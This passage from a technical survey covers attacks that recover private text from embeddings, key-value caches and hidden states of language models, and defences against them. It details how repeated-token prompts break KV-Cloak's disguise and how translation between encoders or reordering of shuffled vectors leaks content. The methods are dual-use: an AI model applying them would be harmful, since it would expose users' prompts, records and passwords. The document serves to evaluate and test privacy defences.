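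However, the comparison strongly favours Zero2Text. Vec2Text normally trains on millions of pairs, and ALGEN can reuse its 1,000 pairs for every embedding in the database. Zero2Text needs no leaked pairs because each query creates a new one, but it submitted an average of 2,180 texts for each embedding it attacked. At that rate, attacking a database of a million embeddings would take more than two billion queries.

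### Translating embeddings without any pairs

An attacker with neither pairs nor access to the encoder can still compare the overall shapes of two collections of embeddings. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces vec2vec, which learns to translate between two encoders' embeddings using collections that come from entirely different texts.

Vec2vec uses small neural networks instead of a single matrix. Training adjusts them so that another network can't distinguish translated embeddings from real ones. It also requires that translating an embedding into the other model's space and back returns roughly the original, and that similar embeddings stay similar after translation.

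This can work only if the collections have distinctive shapes. If embeddings followed a bell curve equally wide in every direction, rotating the whole collection would leave its shape unchanged, and the attacker couldn't tell which rotation was correct. Real embeddings form uneven clusters, and Jha and colleagues argue that different encoders arrange them in similar ways.

Vec2vec was trained on a million embeddings from each encoder. When it translated embeddings from GTR to GTE, which build on different language models, the closest of 8,192 candidates was the correct one 93% of the time, compared with almost never without translation. Among three encoders built on BERT, though, untranslated embeddings already matched at least 99% of the time, so the high scores for those encoders are little evidence of how well the method works.

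This attack needs a fairly large stolen database. In the GTE-to-GTR direction, reducing the stolen embeddings from a million to 50,000 lowered the share of correct matches from 92% to 81%, and reducing them to 10,000 lowered it to 1%. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) proposes linear transformations for the same kind of alignment.

#### What the translations reveal

Jha and colleagues tested whether translated embeddings reveal the topics of tweets, the diseases in patient records and the content of company emails.

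Each tweet's translated embedding was compared with the embeddings of 19 topic names. When tweets were translated between encoders built on different models, the closest topic was correct for 24% to 37% of them. With real embeddings from a single encoder, it was correct for 24% to 34%, so translation lost little of the topic information that this test can detect.

Inferring information from the patient records was harder. Jha and colleagues counted a success if any of the ten disease descriptions closest to a record's embedding, out of 2,673, applied to the patient. Between encoders built on different models, they succeeded for 9% to 36% of records, compared with 3% to 20% without translation and 76% to 100% with real embeddings from a single encoder. The translations therefore revealed some medical information but lost most of what the original embeddings contained.

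An existing attack generated text from the translated embeddings of 50 emails from the energy company Enron. GPT-4o rated the generated text as revealing information about up to 80% of the emails, depending on the encoders. Some of the text contained names, dates or financial details. Revealing information about an email is a much looser standard than recovering its wording. For example, one reconstruction mentioned an upcoming expense statement, where the original email asked for approval of an expense report.

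### What access does each attack need?

The table lists what an attacker needs besides their own models and public data. An attacker who can query the encoder can create pairs by submitting their own texts.

| Attack | Known pairs | Queries for each target | Stolen embeddings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face reconstruction | None | Up to 450 attempts for a 93% chance of breaking in | None, only match scores |
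| Vec2Text | Millions | One or more for each correction | 1 |
| ALGEN | Up to 1,000 in the main tests | None | 1 |
| SLImE | Up to 10,000 | None | 1 |
| Zero2Text | None in advance | About 2,180 | 1 |
| vec2vec | None | None | About 50,000 or more |

In ALGEN, the attacker can't compute A, and therefore M, without knowing which texts the leaked embeddings represent, although *Embedding Inference Attack* describes the method as needing only the embeddings.

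An attacker who doesn't know which encoder produced a database may be able to identify it. *Embedding Inference Attack* identified a search system's encoder from 13 candidates, using no output from the system except the documents it returned. The attacker runs the same search with each candidate on a copy of the document collection and eliminates those that return different documents. This usually took only a few queries, but the list of candidates must include the right encoder. If that encoder is open, the attacker can download it and create as many text-embedding pairs as they like, which makes even Vec2Text practical.

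## Which defences remove information and which only disguise it?

A defender can change a representation before storing or sending it. Invertible changes, such as a secret rotation, keep everything the representation revealed about the input, so they protect the input only until an attacker works out how to reverse them. Other changes destroy information, such as using fewer dimensions, averaging several vectors, adding noise or rounding a classifier's scores. An attacker can't reverse these even if they know exactly how the defence works, but the lost information can also make the representation less useful.

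Suppose the defender in the running example multiplies the output (4, 2) by the secret matrix Q = [0 −1; 1 0], which rotates it to (−2, 4). The attacker now sees QWx instead of Wx. Because Q is invertible, QW has the same null space as W, so the rotation removes no further information about x. Anyone who learns Q can multiply by Q⁻¹ to recover (4, 2).

### Why one secret matrix is not enough

An attacker who knows some of the original vectors and their disguised versions can solve for the matrix Q, just as ALGEN's attacker learns a map between two embedding spaces. If the vectors have d entries, d linearly independent examples are enough.

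Fewer examples can be enough if Q is a rotation, because rotations preserve lengths and angles. With k known vectors, the attacker can calculate the part of any other vector that lies in their span, and the length of the rest. *Breaching Euclidean Distance-Preserving Data Perturbation Using Few Known Inputs* (2009) tested an attack on data disguised this way. On a dataset with 16 attributes, an attacker who knew four records could estimate another with an error below 7% more than 80% of the time.

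An attacker with no matching examples can compare the disguised data with similar data of their own. If the original vectors have covariance matrix C, the disguised ones have QCQᵀ. The rotation turns the directions in which the data vary but leaves the amount of variation along each one unchanged. As Sang, Shen and Tian explain in *Reconstructing Data Perturbed by Random Projections When the Mixing Matrix Is Known* (2009), the attacker can match the directions by their variation and so work out Q. (This leaves the sign of each direction open, and it fails when several directions have the same variation.)

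Another method, independent component analysis, doesn't need similar data. If the original attributes are statistically independent and at most one has a normal distribution, it can recover them from an equal number of mixtures, apart from their order and scale. Liu, Kargupta and Ryan describe the method in *Random Projection-Based Multiplicative Data Perturbation for Privacy Preserving Distributed Data Mining* (2006) and demonstrate it by separating four mixed audio signals.

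In *An Inversion Attack Against Obfuscated Embedding Matrix in Language Model Inference*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recovered 100% of users' text from a language-model scheme that made the same mistake. The scheme disguised embeddings with a glide reflection, which combines a reflection with a shift.

### KV-Cloak

Luo, Shao and colleagues designed KV-Cloak to protect key-value caches without relying on a fixed matrix alone. Serving software stores the cache in blocks, typically of 16 tokens. Let Y hold one head's keys or values for a block, with one column per token. KV-Cloak stores

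Z = (MY + A)PS

M mixes the entries within each vector, A adds a marker to one column, P shuffles the columns and S mixes the columns together. M, A and S are secret and stay the same for every block, while P is new for each one.

Luo, Shao and colleagues rejected the simpler version Z = MYS because an attacker could submit two prompts and subtract the results to get M(Y₁ − Y₂)S. If the prompts make Y₁ − Y₂ close to a matrix with a single nonzero entry, the result is one column of M times one row of S. Repeating this for other entries reveals both matrices up to a scale factor.

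With the shuffle, the attacker no longer knows which arrangement of columns produced each equation. Sixteen columns can be arranged in about 21 trillion ways, which Luo, Shao and colleagues argued was too many to search.

The server doesn't have to restore the original order. The keys already contain their positions, and attention sums contributions from all tokens, so the result is the same in any order as long as each key stays with its value. The server only has to undo S, find the marker and subtract it. The marker is easy to find because its entries are at least three times as large as the largest value seen in a calibration text.

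KV-Cloak left the scores of all six models unchanged on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. On SQuAD, a reading test, no score changed by more than 0.006 out of 1. KV-Cloak added 15 milliseconds per gigabyte of cache, or 0.45% of the time the model takes to process the prompt. Encrypting the cache with the standard cipher AES took 3,021 milliseconds per gigabyte in the same timing test. AES can probably run much faster than that, since processors with built-in AES instructions can encrypt several gigabytes per second.

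### How repeated text breaks KV-Cloak

In November 2026, Yi and colleagues showed that an attacker can make the shuffle irrelevant by submitting a prompt that repeats one token. All the value vectors in a first-layer block are then identical, so changing their order has no effect, and only the marker moves.

Suppose a block has two tokens, M is the identity, S = [1 1; 1 −1]/√2 and the marker is (10, 10). The repeated token has the vector (4, 2). Before S mixes the columns, the block is either [14 4; 12 2] or [4 14; 2 12], depending on where the shuffle puts the marker. The cache therefore contains one of these:

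[12.7 7.1; 9.9 7.1] or [12.7 −7.1; 9.9 −7.1]

Subtracting the second from the first cancels the repeated token and leaves [0 14.1; 0 14.1]. The columns of this matrix are multiples of the marker, so the attacker learns the marker's direction.

With 16 tokens, the 21 trillion shuffles give only 16 different results, one for each position of the marker. The differences between these results reveal the marker and the rows of S, but not the order of the rows. The attacker then finds M by comparing the repeated token's disguised vector with the true one, which they can compute from the public weights. One known vector is enough because KV-Cloak's M only rotates pairs of entries, whereas a general rotation would require more than one.

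Luo, Shao and colleagues knew that shuffling repeated tokens has no visible effect, and they added the marker partly to deal with this. Instead, the marker gave the attacker a fixed reference point.

An attacker needs about 54 blocks on average to see the marker in all 16 positions. In trials with 100 different sets of secrets, a prompt of 1,024 tokens was long enough 60 times, and one of 2,048 tokens was long enough all 100 times. After seeing the marker in every position, the attacker can remove the disguise from other users' blocks and look up their tokens, which is how Yi and colleagues identified every token in the tests described earlier.

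A language model that guessed the order of the tokens within each block put only 28.6% of them in the right position. An attacker may not need the order, though. In one test, the attacker knew the rest of a request and had 100 candidates for a password, card number or similar private value. The recovered tokens identified the right candidate 97.5% of the time.

The attack works only if the attacker's prompt and the victim's pass through the same secrets. When Yi and colleagues replaced the secrets, the old estimates recovered 0.4% of the tokens, but a new probe brought recovery back to 100%. KV-Cloak's designers acknowledged the vulnerability on November 17, 2026.

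Yi and colleagues propose encrypting the cache instead. Encryption is also invertible, but cryptographers design ciphers such as AES to withstand attackers who choose the inputs. The prototype by Yi and colleagues took between 103 and 555 milliseconds to protect a prompt's cache on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with about 33 milliseconds for a basic version of KV-Cloak. The server must still decrypt the cache to use it, so encrypting it in storage doesn't protect the prompt from someone who controls the running model.

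### Random projection

Using fewer dimensions hides part of the input even from an attacker who knows every secret. Liu, Kargupta and Ryan proposed this for organisations that want an outsider to analyse their combined data without seeing the records. Each organisation multiplies its records by the same random k × n matrix R, with k < n. If the entries of R are independent, with mean zero and variance 1/k, then RᵀR equals the identity on average, so (Rx)ᵀ(Rx′) equals xᵀx′ on average. The analyst can therefore still estimate the distances between records and group similar ones.

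The protection comes from the null space of R. A random row space of fewer than n dimensions almost never contains any attribute's direction, so the output doesn't determine any attribute exactly. Basic independent component analysis can't recover the attributes either, because it needs at least as many outputs as attributes.

An attacker who has n linearly independent records and their projections can still solve for R, just as they would for a secret rotation. They could also get R from one of the participating organisations, since all of them use the same matrix. Knowing R doesn't restore the part of each record that lies in its null space, but the attacker can now use knowledge about the data to estimate that part.

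Sang and colleagues developed two attacks of this kind, assuming the attacker knows R and has a sample of similar records. For sparse, independent attributes, one attack finds a record with a small sum of absolute values, after adjusting for each attribute's mean and variance. For data that follow a bell curve, the other chooses the most likely record that fits the output, which is the mean-and-covariance estimate from an earlier section. They reported high recovery rates in 2009 and in *Effective reconstruction of data perturbed by random projections* (2012). Their recovery rate is the share of entries with a relative error below a chosen limit. A high rate doesn't mean that R preserved those entries, because the attack may have predicted them from what is typical of similar records.

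### Pooling and shuffling a document index

Some search systems store a page image as about a thousand vectors, one for each small patch of the page. Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices*, trained an image generator on about 683,000 public pages to redraw pages from these vectors. They also tested two protections that do little harm to search. Pooling merges groups of similar vectors, and shuffling stores a page's vectors in random order.

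The table shows results for 2,000 test pages. Word recall is the share of a page's words that text-recognition software could read in the reconstruction. The last column shows how often the reconstruction matched its source page better than any other page in a set of 19,252.

| What the attacker had | Vectors per page | Word recall | Source page ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original index | 1,241 | 47.4% | 98.4% |
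| Pooled by a factor of 3 | 413 | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Pooled by a factor of 9 | 137 | 8.1% | 0.5% |
| Shuffled | 1,241 | 8.4% | 3.8% |
| Shuffled, then reordered by the attacker | 1,241 | 23.1% | 93.5% |
| Baseline: most similar training page | – | 23.4% | 19.9% |

Pooling removes information about the vectors' values, while shuffling removes only their order, even though the two look equally effective against the basic attack. If pooling averages (4, 2) and (2, 2), the result is (3, 2), which is also the average of (5, 1) and (1, 3). For shuffling, specifying the order of 1,241 vectors takes about 11,000 bits, while the vectors themselves, with 320 16-bit entries each, occupy more than 6 million bits.

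Even the order wasn't lost, because the encoder computes each vector in the context of the whole page, which leaves clues about where its patch was. Liu, Zhang and Xiao trained a second model on public pages to predict these positions. Its predictions were off by an average of 1.8 rows and 4.5 columns, which was accurate enough to identify most of the source pages.

The reordered index revealed less about the wording. Word recall was no better than the baseline, which returns the most similar training page and gets many common words right. But recall of numbers, capitalised words and acronyms was 21.2%, compared with 14.6% for the baseline.

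The attack was also much weaker on a second encoder. Word recall from the original index was only 7.9%, and reordering a shuffled index identified 11.2% of pages, fewer than the baseline's 15.4%. Training on the same pages didn't close the gap, so something about the second encoder made it harder to attack.

Nobody has shown how to invert a pooled index, but the low scores don't prove that the text is gone. Even the smallest index contains 137 × 320 = 43,840 numbers per page, more than enough to encode a few thousand characters of text. Pooling by 9 also gave slightly higher word recall than pooling by 3, which suggests that the scores reflect the limits of the attack more than the information left in the index. Liu, Zhang and Xiao did not try to recover the positions of pooled vectors.

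### Differential privacy

Differential privacy sets a standard for how much noise is enough. A randomised procedure F is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two inputs x and x′ that it is meant to make hard to tell apart, and any set T of possible outputs,

P(F(x) is in T) ≤ e^ε · P(F(x′) is in T) + δ

If δ = 0, seeing the output can change the odds between x and x′ by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε = 0.5 this factor is 1.65, so an attacker who started with even odds can end up at most 62% confident in either input. A positive δ allows a small probability of a larger leak. The guarantee holds whatever the attacker knows about the data or the procedure, and no later processing of the output can weaken it.

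For a linear layer, suppose any two inputs differ by a vector of length at most D. (Systems can enforce such a limit by shortening long vectors.) Their outputs then differ by at most σ₁D, where σ₁ is the largest singular value of W. For ε below 1, independent bell-curve noise in each output gives the guarantee if its standard deviation is at least

τ = σ₁D · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

The null space doesn't reduce the noise required, because the guarantee also has to cover inputs that differ only in the row space.

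In the running example, σ₁ = √3. With D = 1, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the formula gives noise with a standard deviation of 16.8, even though the outputs of two customers differ by at most 1.73. One customer's output would be practically useless, but the noise in the average over 10,000 customers would have a standard deviation of only 0.17. Differential privacy therefore works much better for statistics about many people than for a single representation that a model must use.

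Luo, Shao and colleagues ran into this problem in their earlier comparison of noise with KV-Cloak. They set ε to 100 million, which makes the formal guarantee meaningless because the odds could change by a factor with 43 million digits. Even so, the protection, which also shortened about half of the vectors, reduced Llama 3.1 8B's reading score from 0.708 to 0.026. LLaMA 7B's score fell from 0.646 to zero, even though the search attack still worked on its last layer. This can happen because the attacker needs keys and values from only one layer, while the model has to use noisy ones from every layer.

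### Noise on hidden states

In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (May 2026), Bell looked for a useful compromise for hidden states. He tested 1,536 combinations of noise, model and layer across five language models. The attacker saw one noisy hidden state and tried to pick the right prompt from a list of 50,000.

Bell counted noise as moderately useful if the model's most likely next token stayed the same at least half the time, and as moderately private if the best attacker succeeded at most half the time. None of the 1,536 combinations met both conditions, even with the usefulness requirement lowered to 20%. At 10%, three qualified, all from early layers of GPT-2 small.

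#### Why noise in only some directions fails

One design that initially seemed promising added noise only in directions that had little effect on the model's predictions but a large effect on the distances between hidden states. On Mistral 7B, an attacker who chose the closest candidate succeeded 7% of the time against this design, compared with 93% to 95% against others that changed the predictions by a similar amount.

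This advantage disappeared when the attacker knew where the noise was. Suppose the candidates are (4, 2), (5, 5) and (2, 2), and the defender adds noise only to the second entry, so that (4, 2) becomes (4, 40). The candidate closest to (4, 40) is (5, 5), which is wrong, but an attacker who ignores the second entry finds (4, 2).

More generally, the attacker can measure the distance from a noisy state z to a candidate h as

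(z − h)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − h)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise. This gives little weight to noisy directions and a lot to quiet ones. (When some directions have no noise at all, Σ has no inverse, so Bell adds a small constant to its diagonal.) With this distance, the attacker identified every prompt on Mistral 7B at every noise level tested. The noise affected only 128 of the model's 4,096 directions, so the rest were still exact.

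Spreading the noise over all directions creates a different problem. If the predictions can tolerate a total noise variance of V, and the hidden state has d equally important directions, then at least one direction gets a variance of at most V/d. Two states that differ by a fixed amount along that direction become easier to distinguish as d grows. Bell proves a version of this for directions that differ in importance. But real prompts may never differ along the direction with the least noise, so the theorem alone doesn't explain why all the combinations failed.

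Another design adds more noise to the entries that matter less to the model's predictions. At a high setting, it kept the attacker's success at or below 0.1% in all 32 layers tested, but it also reduced usefulness. A stronger attack, which used the hidden states at every position in GPT-2 small, recovered 94% of 32-token prompts exactly when no noise was added, 22.6% with equal noise in every entry, and none with this design. The last two figures are not a fair comparison, because the same nominal setting gives this design far more noise.

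#### Limits of the study

The 1,536 tests cover only Gaussian noise and a single hidden state from the last token of a short prompt. Other defences, such as rounding, might protect the prompt better. The attacker also had a list containing the right prompt, and picking it out is much easier than reconstructing unknown text.

Changing the model may help more than changing the noise. Bell trained small language models that make predictions from only a narrow part of the hidden state, so noise can be added to the rest. One of these models was both moderately private and moderately useful, which none of the noise designs had achieved. But these models were much worse at predicting text, with a loss of at least 5.80 per token compared with 4.23 for an ordinary model of the same size.

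### How to test a defence

Pseudoinverse error can make a weak defence look strong. If an attacker applies W⁺ to the rotated output (−2, 4) from the start of this section, they get (−2.67, 3.33, 0.67), which has a squared error of 37.7 relative to the true input (3, 1, 1). An attacker who undoes the rotation first gets (2, 0, 2), with a squared error of 3, the same as with no defence.

The original tests of KV-Cloak had a similar weakness. Luo, Shao and colleagues ran their inversion, search and repetition attacks on the disguised cache and recovered text that was no better than random. But none of those attacks involved working out the secrets, so the results only show that the disguise works against attackers who don't try to remove it.

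A more informative test uses the strongest available attacker who knows how the defence works. The attacker should have everything except the secret keys, and should be able to submit inputs under the same keys if real users can. They should train any decoder on protected outputs, and look up candidates directly when the possible inputs can be listed. The tester can then compare the results with what the same attacker could guess without the output, and check how useful the protected representation still is.

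Even careful testing gives only a lower bound on how much a defence leaks, because someone may later find a better attack. Differential privacy gives an upper bound that holds for every attack, but the bound is low enough to be useful only when ε is small.
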